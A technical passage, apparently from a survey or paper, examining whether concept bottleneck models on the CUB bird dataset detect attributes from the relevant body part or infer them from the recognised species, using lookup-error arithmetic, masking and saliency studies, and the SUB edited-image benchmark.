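With class-level labels, the species determines all 112 attribute labels. A model that recognises a black tern from its head can get "black wing" right without using the wing. Saralajew and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model always identifies the species correctly, looks up its attributes in a table and reaches a concept accuracy of 100%. Real models sometimes misidentify the species, but inferring attributes from it still gives them a high score.

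### The error of a lookup predictor

A lookup predictor names a species $\hat{y}_i$ for photograph $i$ and then copies that species' row from the table $m$ of class-level labels. Its prediction for attribute $j$ is $m_{\hat{y}_i j}$, and the label is $m_{y_i j}$. If the species is right, all 112 predictions match the labels. If the species is wrong, the predictor makes one mistake for every attribute on which the two rows differ. Let $d(s, s')$ be the number of attributes on which species $s$ and $s'$ differ. The share of wrong predictions over $N$ photographs and $k$ attributes is

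$$\text{lookup error} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(y_i, \hat{y}_i) = \text{species error} \times \frac{\bar{d}}{k},$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average of $d(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$ over the photographs with the wrong species. The second step works because $d$ is zero whenever the species is right.

Suppose a lookup predictor names the wrong species for two birds out of ten. One of the wrong species differs from the correct one on 8 attributes, and the other differs on 30. The predictor then gets 38 of the 1,120 image-attribute pairs wrong, so its attribute error is 3.4% while its species error is 20%.

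The ordinary species classifier that Koh and colleagues trained, without any attribute labels, was wrong on 17.5% of the test photographs. If the species it confused differ on 20 of the 112 attributes on average, a lookup predictor built on it would have an attribute error of

$$0.175 \times \frac{20}{112} = 3.1\%.$$

"Concept Bottleneck Models" reports attribute errors of 3.1% to 3.4% for its models. A model trained only to recognise species could have matched these error rates by looking up each species' attributes in a table, because every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels.

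The figure of 20 is illustrative. If a fifth of each species' attributes are marked "present", two unrelated species would differ on about 36 attributes. People and models mostly confuse species that look alike, so the real figure is probably lower than 36.

A result from Saralajew and colleagues gives a rough range for how many attributes differ between the rows of two confused species. They matched the attribute predictions of a concept embedding model (CEM) to the closest species row. That row was 3.9 attributes away on average, and it belonged to the right species for 70.5% of the photographs. The model's concept accuracy was 94.9%, so the right row was 5.7 attributes away on average. The difference of 1.8 comes entirely from the 29.5% of photographs where the closest row was the wrong one, so on those the right row was about 6 attributes further away on average. The two rows must therefore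 differ on at least 6 attributes on average, and at most on the sum of their distances from the predictions, which averages no more than 33. For the ordinary classifier, differences of 6 to 33 attributes would give lookup errors from 0.9% to 5.1%. The range is only a guide, because the two models may confuse different species.

The formula can also be turned around. For each published model, one can ask how different the confused species would have to be for a lookup on the model's own species predictions to do only as well as its attribute scores:

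| Model | Species error | Attribute error | Average difference at which a lookup would tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM (Koh and colleagues) | 19.9% | 3.1% | 17 attributes |
| Independent CBM (Koh and colleagues) | 24.0% | 3.4% | 16 attributes |
| Sequential CBM (Koh and colleagues) | 24.3% | 3.4% | 16 attributes |
| Joint CBM (Saralajew and colleagues) | 27.4% | 5.2% | 21 attributes |
| CEM (Saralajew and colleagues) | 23.1% | 5.1% | 25 attributes |

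If the species a model wrongly predicts differ from the correct ones on fewer attributes than the last column shows, someone could improve its concept accuracy by replacing its attribute scores with the table's labels for the species it predicts. All five figures are within the rough range, so the published scores don't rule this out for any of the models.

### The comparison with a linear probe

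Koh and colleagues fitted a linear probe to their ordinary classifier. The probe's attribute error was 9.3%, about three times that of the bottleneck models. They took this as a sign that training a model on the attributes directly helps, compared with trying to recover them afterwards.

A lookup on the same classifier would almost certainly have done better than the probe. The lookup's error would reach 9.3% only if the confused species differed on about 60 attributes. The average species has only about 22 attributes, so even two species with no attributes in common would typically differ on about 45, which would give an error of 7%.

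The probe does worse because it predicts each attribute from a fixed weighted sum of the network's activations. Looking up attributes by species requires first picking the species with the highest score, which a weighted sum can't do. The 9.3% therefore shows that the attributes are hard to read from the classifier with weighted sums, not that a species classifier lacks the information needed to predict class-level labels.

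In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) also read attributes out of an ordinary species classifier that was right on 82.7% of the test photographs. For each attribute, they used the network layer from which a small predictor could recover it best. They treat the sequential CBM from Koh and colleagues as an upper bound on what a model can learn about the attributes from the data, but it may not be one when the labels are class-level. If the species their classifier confuses differ on 20 attributes, predicting the species and looking up its attributes would give an error of 3.1%, slightly lower than the sequential CBM's 3.4%.

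Kazhdan and colleagues also supplied attribute labels for 15 photographs of each species, or 3,000 in total. All photographs of a species have the same labels, so one per species would have been enough to fill in the whole table.

### Why a score against these labels cannot separate the two explanations

A model may achieve high concept accuracy by detecting each attribute from the part of the bird that shows it, or by recognising the species and inferring the attributes. It may also do some of both, for example by detecting the bird's overall colour and inferring the colour of its tail.

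A label can help to choose between these explanations only if it contains information about the photograph beyond the species, and class-level labels contain none. In symbols, $P(c \mid x, y) = P(c \mid y)$, which means that once the species $y$ is known, the photograph $x$ doesn't help to predict the label $c$. For example, a clearer photograph of the wing can help to identify the species, but the wing's appearance in that photograph doesn't affect the label assigned to the species.

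This also determines what the best possible attribute predictor looks like. If a photograph leaves some doubt about the species, the probability that attribute $j$ has the label "present" is

$$P(c_j = 1 \mid x) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\, m_{sj},$$

the total probability of all the species that have the attribute in the table. Suppose that a bird has a 40% chance of being species A, a 35% chance of being B and a 25% chance of being C, and that only A has a black crown. A simple lookup picks A, predicts a black crown and is right 40% of the time. A weighted lookup adds up the probabilities, predicts no black crown and is right 60% of the time. The estimate of 3.1% above is for the simple kind, so a lookup predictor with good probabilities could do better.

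A concept predictor trained on class-level labels with an ordinary loss does best when its scores equal these sums. The better it fits the labels, the more closely its outputs resemble those of a weighted lookup, whatever the network does internally. Its outputs could still differ from the lookup's on unusual birds, such as one with a combination of attributes that no species in the table has. But every bird in the CUB test set belongs to one of the 200 training species, so the table always has a row for it. *SUB* likewise objects that the original evaluation could not show whether a model had learned to identify attributes or had memorised each species' list.

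The CEM in the audit was not a simple lookup, because a lookup's predictions would match some row exactly, and the CEM's were 3.9 attributes away from the closest. A weighted lookup can produce predictions that match no row. If three species are about equally likely, it predicts the attributes that at least two of them share, and the resulting list may not belong to any species. An imperfect detector's predictions would also be a few attributes away from the nearest row.

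The two explanations lead to different predictions when a bird doesn't look like most of its species. For the black terns with white underparts, a detector predicts white and a lookup predicts black. The class-level label is black, so only the lookup is scored as correct. A lookup that identifies the species correctly is scored as correct on every attribute, however unusual the bird looks. The number of points an accurate detector would lose on such birds depends on the workers' error rate, which is unknown.

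Looking at which photographs have attribute mistakes also doesn't distinguish a detector from a lookup predictor. Shin and colleagues found that species error rises quickly with the number of wrong attributes, and that a single wrong attribute is associated with a 25% increase. Both kinds of model would show this pattern, since a detector's mistake about the wing can lead its class predictor to the wrong species, and a lookup predictor that gets the species wrong will make mistakes about the attributes as a result.

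Other measures, such as F1 and AUC, have the same limitation. A lookup predictor that always names the right species scores 1 on both. In the worked example, suppose that the predictor wrongly adds half of the 20 differing attributes and misses the other half. If a fifth of the labels are "present", its F1 would be 0.92, the same as Koh and colleagues report for their bottleneck models. This match adds no new evidence, because under these assumptions F1 follows directly from the error rate.

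### The points for predicting "absent"

Concept accuracy on CUB is also high for a simpler reason: a model that marks nothing as present already scores about 79%.

The model in *SUB* that does almost exactly this uses a separate network for each attribute, which is meant to stop it from using clues to one attribute to predict another. When the benchmark's synthetic images gave a bird a new attribute, the model marked that attribute as present in only 0.39% of cases. It never marked a removed attribute as present, so it got a perfect score on that part of the test.

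In training, Koh and colleagues gave more weight to mistakes on "present" labels, in proportion to how rare those labels are for each attribute, so that the model would not learn to predict "absent" most of the time. The concept accuracy they report is not weighted this way, so a correct "absent" counts as much as a correct "present".

Comparing a score with 79% is therefore more informative than comparing it with zero. A model that marks nothing gets about 23 attributes wrong on each photograph. The joint CBM from Koh and colleagues gets about 3.5 wrong, so it avoids 85% of those mistakes. The CBM and CEM in the audit get between 5 and 6 wrong and avoid about 75%. These are improvements, but a lookup predictor that misidentifies the species 17.5% of the time would also avoid about 85%, if the confused species differ on 20 attributes.

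The many "absent" labels also make wrong species less costly. Imagine a predictor that copies the right row whenever the CEM in the audit names the right species, which is 76.9% of the time, and otherwise marks every attribute absent. It would score

$$0.769 + 0.231 \times 0.794 = 95.2\%,$$

slightly more than the 94.9% of the CEM itself. Such a predictor is artificial, since it would have to know when the species was wrong. But it shows how close a model can get to current scores with no information about attributes on nearly a quarter of the photographs.

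### What Koh and colleagues claimed for the score

Koh and colleagues argue that concept accuracy can show how well predicted attributes match the true ones. They reason that if a model has perfect concept accuracy "across all possible inputs", its predictions align with the true concepts, but if its accuracy is low, they might not. Attribute errors on their test images are low, so they infer that the alignment is probably good.

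On CUB, the test differs from the ideal case in two ways. First, the test photographs are a small part of the possible inputs. They include few birds whose attributes differ from those of their species, and none from a species outside the table. Koh and colleagues' footnote warning about skewed validation images covers this problem. Second, the score compares predictions with the species table, not with the true attributes of each bird. More test photographs would not solve this, because their labels would come from the same table.

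The knee x-rays in the same paper support the argument better, because the grade doesn't determine the findings. A model that predicted the findings from the grade alone would still make mistakes about the bone spurs, so a low error on the findings is evidence that the model gets information from the x-ray besides the grade.

Even there, Koh and colleagues conclude that task and concept accuracy alone are "insufficient" for judging how effective corrections will be. When they replaced the class predictor with a simpler, linear one, the errors before corrections stayed about the same, but corrections helped less.

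In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) argued for a stricter requirement, that the prediction of a concept should depend on the relevant part of the image. The prediction of a wing attribute, for example, should depend on the wing. A lookup predictor fails this requirement, however high its concept accuracy, unless it identifies the species from the wing.

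### The case for detection

None of this shows that CBMs use a lookup. The best argument that they don't is that species share attributes. The filter keeps an attribute only if at least 10 species have it, and the average is about 40 species, or roughly 1,200 training photographs. To predict "black wing" by lookup, a network has to learn to recognise every black-winged species, each from about 30 photographs. Learning what a black wing looks like may well be easier, and if it is, nothing in training would favour the lookup.

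The vote may also help a model learn to detect attributes, because it removes many of the workers' mistakes. When an attribute hardly varies within a species and is usually visible, such as a crow's black wings, a model that detects the attribute and one that infers it from the species would give the same correct answer, so a good detector would also score highly.

Koh and colleagues have some evidence that it matters that species share attributes. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using one type of place for each species in the training images. They reshuffled the places in the test images, so a species trained on forest paths might appear in a coffee shop. The ordinary classifier got the species wrong 63% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models, whose attribute error was about 7%. They explain that many species share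 each attribute, so it appears on many backgrounds and its label is less closely tied to any one of them.

Looking up attributes from the ordinary classifier's species predictions could match that 7% only if the confused species differed on fewer than about 13 attributes. Learning from attribute labels therefore probably made the models more robust. But the experiment removes only background clues, so a model can still use a bird's head to infer the colour of its tail. The bottleneck models' species and attribute errors also both roughly doubled, so looking up attributes from their own species predictions would still match their attribute scores if the confused species differed on 16 or 17 attributes.

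Another experiment, which trained the models on smaller samples of the data, casts some doubt on the idea that attributes are easier to learn than species. The sequential x-ray model needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to match the ordinary one. But on birds, the independent and sequential models, which learn the attributes without regard to the species, were less accurate than the ordinary classifier at every sample size. This is weak evidence, because one or two wrong attributes can be enough to change the predicted species.

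Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, used playing cards to test the effect of sharing more directly. Each synthetic image shows three cards, and the model predicts which cards are present and then the poker hand. In one version of the dataset, each of six hands always consists of the same three cards, so the hand determines the cards just as a bird's species determines its class-level attributes. Some cards appear in only one hand, and others in two or three.

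The models trained on this version identified the cards with 99.99% accuracy. Furby and colleagues then estimated how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction, and found that for most cards the prediction did not depend mainly on the card itself. The two and four of hearts, for example, always appear together, so a model cannot learn from the labels which is which.

The four of clubs and the four of spades were exceptions, as the models did use the right card to predict them. Each appears in two hands, with different cards alongside it each time. Sharing a concept between classes can therefore lead a model to detect it even when the labels are class-level, but it doesn't always. The five of diamonds appears in three of the six hands, yet in images of a pair, its prediction relied on the five of clubs.

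A typical CUB attribute appears in about 40 species, so the attributes that appear with it vary more than the cards that appeared together in this experiment. CUB attributes also overlap more, because a bird with a black back often has black wings and a black tail. Guessing that a model detects the attribute itself is therefore reasonable for some CUB attributes but not for others, and concept accuracy can't show which. In the card experiment, concept accuracy was 99.9% for models trained on freely mixed cards, which mostly used the right card, and slightly higher for the models that mostly did not.

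## Which parts of the bird do the attribute predictions depend on?

If a model detects black wings, its score for "black wing" should depend mainly on the wing. CUB is well suited to testing this because its keypoints mark where each part of the bird is. Researchers began in 2021 by looking at heat maps, and later hid parts of the bird to see how the scores changed. They have consistently found that ordinary concept models rely on much more than the named part. It is less clear how much the class-level labels contribute to this.

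### Heat maps of single photographs

Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its estimated influence on a score. The simplest of their three methods measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this sensitivity over noisy copies of the photograph, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a reference image to the photograph.

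For wing pattern, they averaged the maps for solid, spotted and striped wings. The averaged map covered the whole bird for both a jointly trained CBM and an independently trained one. For leg colour, none of the three methods highlighted the leg. The maps for bill shape also concentrated on areas outside the bill. Both models had predicted these attributes correctly, so wrong predictions don't explain the maps.

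Training to predict species can't be the only cause of the pattern, because the independent model's concept predictor isn't trained that way. But both models were trained on class-level labels, which could have had a similar effect.

This evidence is weak because it consists of a few photographs, with no overall score. Margeloiu and colleagues also suggest that existing saliency methods, including those they used, may not suit concept models. A map that covers the whole bird could mean that the model uses the whole bird, or that the method can't locate what the model uses.

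### Distance from the keypoint

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the heat maps into a score. They cropped each photograph to the bird, found the strongest point of an attribute's map and drew a box of 90 by 90 pixels around it. The attribute passes if the annotated part lies inside the box. With $I_j$ for the photographs that have attribute $j$, $r_j(x)$ for the position of its part in photograph $x$, and $B_j(x)$ for the box, the score over $k$ attributes is

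$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x \in I_j}\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x) \subseteq B_j(x)\big].$$

Ordinary CBMs scored between 18.9% and 26.2% with five convolutional networks, and between 11.7% and 13.7% with three transformers, a newer type of image network. The transformers named the species about as well as the convolutional networks did. If the crops are 224 pixels wide, a common size for these networks, the box covers about 16% of the picture. A randomly placed box would then contain the part up to 16% of the time, so the transformers did no better than chance.

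In one example that doesn't rely on the maps, a model gave a bird an 86.4% probability of having a grey forehead. When Huang and colleagues removed the head from the picture, the probability was still 82.7%.

The scores depend heavily on how one reads a heat map. Huang and colleagues also tested a label-free CBM, which gets its attribute labels from pretrained image and language models instead of people, and it scored between 12% and 32%. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the same method on CUB's own attributes. It counted an attribute as correctly located if the keypoint fell anywhere in the area where the map reached at least half its maximum, and the model passed about 60% of the time. Such an area can cover much of the bird, so this test is more lenient than one that uses a small box, though the networks also differed.

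### Hiding the part

Hiding a part and checking whether the score changes avoids having to interpret a map. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by painting a black patch over one part of the bird at a time. The patch reached up to 30% of the image width from the part's centre, but left out any pixel closer to another part. They then measured the average change in an attribute's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, after hiding either the part it describes or an unrelated one.

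| Model | Own part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |

ProbCBM is a variant that also estimates how uncertain each attribute prediction is. The scores changed by at most 3.5 points for the CEM and ProbCBM, and by about 11 points for the plain CBM. Saralajew and colleagues summarise these results as a change in concept accuracy of at most 3.5 points, but that figure is the change in the scores and leaves out the plain CBM.

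The small numbers in the first column are weaker evidence than they look, because the average, as Raman and colleagues define it, includes attributes that the bird doesn't have. Hiding a black wing shouldn't change a "yellow wing" score that is already near zero. If about a fifth of the attributes are present, even a perfect detector whose scores for those attributes fell from 1 to 0 would show an average change of only about 0.2. The near match between the two columns is better evidence. Hiding the belly, for example, changed the scores for the back by 0.10.

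Because a black patch could look like black feathers, Raman and colleagues repeated the test with patches in the average colour of the training images. They again found no sign that an attribute's own part mattered more. In another test, they looked only at confident predictions about the tail and gradually enlarged the patch. Even large patches reduced the model's confidence only slightly.

Their artificial images help explain why. Each image contains several shapes, and the shape in one place can't be predicted from the shapes elsewhere. Hiding the relevant shape changed the plain CBM's scores by 0.500, while hiding another shape changed them by only 0.052. This kind of model can therefore base a prediction mostly on the right place when the other places carry no information about it. It fails to do so on CUB, probably in large part because the parts of a bird are closely related.

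That explanation doesn't fit every model. The CEM's scores changed by 0.380 and 0.355 on the artificial images, so it hardly distinguished the right shape from the others even there. The plain CBM wasn't strictly local either, because adversarial changes could push a score from one extreme to the other without altering the relevant shape.

Jeon and colleagues used a similar deletion test on label-free models, with attributes suggested by the language model GPT-4o. They marked the parts in 300 CUB photographs, blacked out the box around the relevant part and compared the attribute's score before and after. Scores fell to 87% and 90% of their original values in two existing models, and to 79% in the model that Jeon and colleagues designed to be more local.

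Going by the reported averages, the first model's scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75, so it would usually still have predicted the attribute as present. The more local model's scores fell to about 0.68, which is also above one half. The test had no comparison in which an unrelated part was blacked out, so some of each drop may come from the black box itself. These models also weren't trained on CUB's class-level labels, so a weak dependence on the named part can arise without them, and the test can't show how much the labels contribute to it.

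### Where the score comes from when the model sees only small patches

To isolate the effect of the labels, Saralajew and colleagues built a model whose scores they could trace without a heat map. The model divides the photograph into overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels and computes how well each patch matches an attribute. The best match becomes the attribute's score, so the position of that patch is exactly where the score came from. However, such small patches make attributes harder to predict.

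They trained one version on class-level labels and another on the workers' answers for each photograph. Neither used keypoints in training. They then measured how often the best patch lay within 0.15 of the image width from the keypoint, or about 34 pixels:

| Part in the attribute's name | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
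| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model found the right area for most head attributes but few others. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that it often used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. With per-image labels, the model's success rates for finding the right area were much closer between head and body attributes.

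The head is useful because it is strong evidence of the species, which determines every class-level label. The tail is a less reliable clue to tail attributes, because the label stays "present" even when the tail is hidden. The model learns to use whichever patch best predicts the label across all the photographs, and for many attributes that is probably a patch on the head.

Per-image labels weaken this shortcut. Two photographs of the same species can have different labels for the tail, and the model can't predict the difference from the head if the head looks the same in both. Saralajew and colleagues also gave uncertain answers less weight in this version, and "not visible" answers counted only a tenth as much as "definitely" answers. Training therefore pushed the model less to guess the attributes of hidden parts. The two versions differ in how the labels are weighted as well as where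 they come from, although both changes follow from using the workers' answers.

A stricter test compared attributes that have the same description but belong to different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail. It measured how often the best patch for "black wing", for example, was closer to the wing than to the tail. The patch was closer to the correct part 51.9% of the time with class-level labels, barely better than the 50% expected by chance, and 56.9% of the time with per-image labels. Even the per-image version often failed to tell apart two parts with the same colour or pattern.

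The figures for different parts aren't fully comparable. The keypoints of the beak, forehead, crown and throat are close together, so a patch almost anywhere on the head will be near the right one. The belly is larger and has only one keypoint, so a patch can show belly feathers and still be more than 34 pixels from it. This favours the head in both columns, so it can't explain why the body's share rose from 0.18 to 0.46 when only the training changed.

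Results for tails and legs were poor with both kinds of label. A point chosen at random in the picture would be within 34 pixels of a given keypoint about 7% of the time. The tail's 1% with class-level labels is below that, which suggests that the model systematically relied on other parts of the picture. Its 8% with per-image labels is no better than random. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that tails and legs are too small and too far from the centre of the bird for this model.

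The test also covers only attributes that are present, that the model predicted correctly, and whose part is visible. It leaves out cases where the model predicts an attribute the bird doesn't have, which may be where another part is most likely to have caused the error.

The preference for the head was found in an unusual model that has to base each score on one small patch of the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues couldn't trace the scores of an ordinary CBM or CEM in this way, because those networks combine information from across the photograph and so might use the whole bird.

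### Blurring parts in a concept embedding model

Saralajew and colleagues used a test that also works on ordinary models. They blurred the part named by an attribute and compared the effect with that of blurring a random area or an unrelated part. They ran the test on a CEM trained on class-level labels and on the class-level version of their patch model.

Blurring the part named in an attribute lowered the CEM's attribute score by 0.034 on average. This was only 0.017 more than blurring a random area and 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Hiding a part of the bird therefore lowered the score slightly, but it hardly mattered which part. Raman and colleagues had found the same pattern with a different kind of mask.

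The same blurring changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases. The vectors that its class predictor receives can change enough to alter the prediction while the scores stay almost the same, so checking the scores would not explain the change. The 19.4% covers only blurs of the named part, so some of those predictions might have changed after any blur of that size.

The patch model's scores fell by 0.437, about 13 times the CEM's drop, but this ratio doesn't measure how much more sensitive the patch model is. Its scores run from −1 to 1, while the CEM's are probabilities from 0 to 1. The two models also use different networks and cropping, and the tests covered different sets of photographs and attributes.

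Probabilities close to 1 also change little when the raw score changes. A fall in the raw score from 5 to 3, for example, lowers the probability only from 0.993 to 0.953. The CEM's small drop in probability could therefore reflect a larger change in the evidence. Comparing parts within the CEM is safer, because the scale is the same throughout.

The patch model's scores fell by 0.755 when the blur covered the head and by 0.135 when it covered other parts. This comparison doesn't rely on the distance to a keypoint, and it supports the finding that predictions about the rest of the bird often depend on the head.

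### When another part is fair evidence

Using another part isn't always a mistake. If a crow's tail is behind a branch, a person can still be confident that the tail is black. Raman and colleagues suggest that hidden parts are one reason models learn to predict tail colour from the chest.

They also show mathematically how well such a model could do. Suppose that it already knows some attributes of a bird perfectly and has to predict another, such as tail colour. It has $s$ possible clues among the known attributes. Each clue occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of the photographs, and when it does, it gives the right answer with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$. Then there is a predictor that never looks at the tail and has an error of at most

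$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The second term is the chance that none of the clues occurs, assuming they occur independently. With ten clues that are each present in 30% of the photographs and wrong 5% of the time, the limit is $0.05 + 0.7^{10}$, or about 8%. This figure is only an illustration, because a bird's attributes aren't independent.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how well each part of a real CUB bird predicts the attributes of other parts. They trained simple classifiers to predict attributes from one part at a time, then compared the average precision for the part the attribute describes with that for other parts. Average precision measures how well a model ranks photographs with an attribute above those without it.

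In one version of the experiment, the network never saw anything outside the chosen part. The right part still had an advantage of only 0.04 to 0.07 over the others, depending on the network. On photographs of faces, with attributes such as smiling or wearing a hat, the advantage was 0.24 to 0.27. Aniraj and colleagues say the advantage is smaller for birds because a bird's head and wing colours are more closely related than a hat and a smile. Some CUB attributes may also be hard to predict from any part, which would keep the advantage small.

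A classifier that sees only the wrong part of the bird can therefore predict many CUB attributes nearly as well as one that sees the part the attribute describes. This is useful to someone who wants the best guess about a hidden tail, but it is a problem for someone who reads "black tail" as a report of what the photograph shows, or who looks at the tail and corrects the predicted score. Raman and colleagues have this second use in mind when they argue that a concept predictor should ignore the other parts even when using them would improve its accuracy.

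Related parts also make the masking tests harder to interpret. A model might recognise a black wing from the wing itself, and use the back and tail only when the wing is hidden. Its score would then barely change. Hiding an unrelated part has an equal effect, which one wouldn't expect from such a model, but hiding one part at a time can't fully rule it out. Studies with edited images provide a stronger test by giving a bird a wing that doesn't match the rest of its body.

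### Models that tie each attribute to its part

Several newer designs try to make each attribute depend on its own part. Huang and colleagues' model compares small regions of the image with 2,000 learned examples of bird parts and predicts attributes from the best matches. It scored between 42% and 71% on their box test without using keypoints in training, and its species accuracy was about the same as an ordinary CBM's. The box-test comparison probably overstates its advantage somewhat, because they located its attributes with its own matching maps but used a general heat-map method for the ordinary models. But blacking out the relevant part did reduce its attribute accuracy considerably.

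Designs like this encourage a model to use the right part but don't force it to. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) builds the restriction into the model. The model has twelve slots, one for each part, and each slot collects information from the image by weighting some patches more than others. The model can use only the wing slot to predict an attribute such as "black wing". The 19 attributes that describe the bird's overall size and shape have their own slot.

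Naming a slot "wing" doesn't make it look at the wing, however. Ramachandram tested how often the patch with the most weight was at most one patch away from the right keypoint, and varied the number of training photographs whose keypoints the model could use:

| Photographs with keypoints | Slot looks at the right part | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
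| 539 | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Just 27 photographs were enough for most of the improvement. Between the first row and the last, the share of slots focused on the right part rose by 62 percentage points, but species accuracy rose by only 2.5 points and the average AUC for the attributes rose only from 0.73 to 0.76. A model can predict wing attributes almost as well when its "wing" slot is focused somewhere other than the wing.

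Even a slot that attends to the right patch may use information from elsewhere in the photograph. A large pretrained network called DINOv3 processes the whole photograph before the slots receive its features, and each patch's features can include information from all the other patches. The wing slot can therefore contain information about the head without attending to it. Aniraj and colleagues tested DINOv3 in this way too. The right part's advantage was only 0.019 when the network processed the whole bird first, compared with 0.070 when it processed one part at a time.

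They address this by finding the parts first and then processing each part's pixels separately. In a model built this way, the right part's advantage rose from 0.035 to 0.056, with roughly twice as much computation. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) also separates the parts at the pixel level. One network finds the keypoints, and a separate network for each region of the bird then predicts that region's attributes from a crop. A check discards crops that don't seem to show the region. The design covers 278 of the 312 attributes and leaves out those that describe the whole bird.

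The region networks can be trained on either the workers' answers or the percentages in CUB's species table. A network trained on the percentages can use the right part of the bird and still learn the wrong answer. In the earlier example of a species with black-crowned males and brown-crowned females, the training target for "black crown" would be 0.58 for every bird. A network given only a female's brown crown would still learn to score "black" higher than "brown".

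## Do the predictions change when an attribute changes and the species does not?

Given a blue jay with a white crown, a model that detects crown colour from the crown should predict white and stop predicting blue. A lookup predictor would still predict blue, and not white, if it recognised the bird as a blue jay.

This test is better at showing that a model fails to detect an attribute than at showing that it succeeds. If the model still predicts a blue crown when the crown is visibly white, it has made a mistake. If it switches to white, it may have detected the new colour, but the change may also have made the bird look like another species whose row includes a white crown.

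Real birds with such mismatched attributes are rare, so researchers have generated pictures of them.

### How SUB makes its birds

The largest set of such pictures is *SUB*, with 38,400 images of 33 CUB species. In each image, one attribute differs from the species' usual value. Bader and colleagues made the images with FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains. When they asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the model drew an ordinary blue jay.

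Their solution, Tied Diffusion Guidance, generates two images at once from the same starting noise. For example, one prompt describes a blue jay with a yellow crown, and the other describes any bird with a yellow crown, which the model can draw easily. Patterns are harder to change than colours, so for patterns the second prompt names a species that has the pattern, such as the brown thrasher for a spotted breast.

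At each step, the method compares the noise that the model predicts for the two images. Where the two predictions are most alike, it replaces both with their average, and elsewhere it leaves them as they are. The share of the predictions that it averages in this way, $\eta$, falls as time $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished picture):

$$\eta(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t > t_{\max} \\ \left(\dfrac{t - t_{\min}}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}}\right)^{k} & \text{if } t_{\min} \leq t \leq t_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{if } t < t_{\min} \end{cases}$$

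For colours and shapes, Bader and colleagues set $t_{\min}$ to 0.2, $t_{\max}$ to 0.9 and $k$ to 10. With these settings, the two images are fully tied until $t = 0.9$, after which the share drops to 21% at $t = 0.8$ and 3% at $t = 0.7$. The yellow crown enters both images early, and the blue jay then develops mostly on its own. Bader and colleagues discard the second image at the end.

Many of the results were still wrong, so most of the work went into filtering:

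1. Bader and colleagues kept the 33 species that FLUX draws reliably. For each of these, a bird classifier correctly identified all 20 test images.
2. They kept the 45 attributes that InternVL-2.5-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, could identify in CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy.
3. They generated 500 images for each of the 1,485 pairs of species and attribute. InternVL rejected images without the new attribute, and they kept the 50 images per pair on which it was most confident. They dropped pairs with fewer than 50 usable images, which left 831.
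4. Four volunteers checked 40 images of each attribute. Bader and colleagues then dropped unreliable attributes, as well as pairs in which the bird had changed too much or already had the attribute.

Filtering left 768 pairs with 50 images each and reduced the number of attributes from 45 to 32. The abstract of *SUB* gives the earlier number, and the summary by EML Munich, the research group behind the benchmark, gives the final one.

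The filtering favours images in which the new attribute is easy to see. In a separate test, people who had to choose among all the options for an attribute picked the new one 94.0% of the time.

### What the concept models predicted

The concept models tested score only 17 of the 32 new attributes, because the usual filter removes the rest. *SUB* reports how often each model marks the new attribute as present and how often it marks the original one as absent. The independently trained CBM had a concept accuracy of 96.7% on CUB. On the edited birds, it marked the new attribute as present in 40.8% of cases and the original as absent in 51.6%.

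Bader and colleagues compare these results with a chance level of 50% and note that every concept model found the new attribute less often than that. However, 50% is the chance level for a model that predicts "present" half the time, which these models don't do. Only about a fifth of CUB's class-level labels are "present". A model that marked attributes at random at that rate would find the new attribute in 20% of cases and drop the original in 80%.

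A fairer comparison is between how often a model marks the new attribute and how often it still marks the original one:

$$D = P(\text{new attribute marked}) - P(\text{original attribute marked}).$$

$D$ is +100 points for a perfect detector, −100 for a lookup predictor that always recognises the original species, and 0 for a model that ignores the picture and marks both attributes at the same rate.

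| Model and training labels | New attribute marked | Original still marked | $D$ (points) | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | −8 | 96.7% |
| Joint CBM, class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | −12 | 96.9% |
| CEM, class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% | +33 | 81.3% |
| Independent CBM, per-image | 32.8% | 26.4% | +6 | 85.3% |
| Joint CBM, per-image | 27.1% | 32.9% | −6 | 86.0% |
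| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | +91 | 82.5% |

The CBMs' $D$ values are all much closer to 0 than to either extreme. A $D$ of 0 is only a rough reference point, because the new and original attributes differ in how common they are. Even so, the values show that these models are far from reliable detectors.

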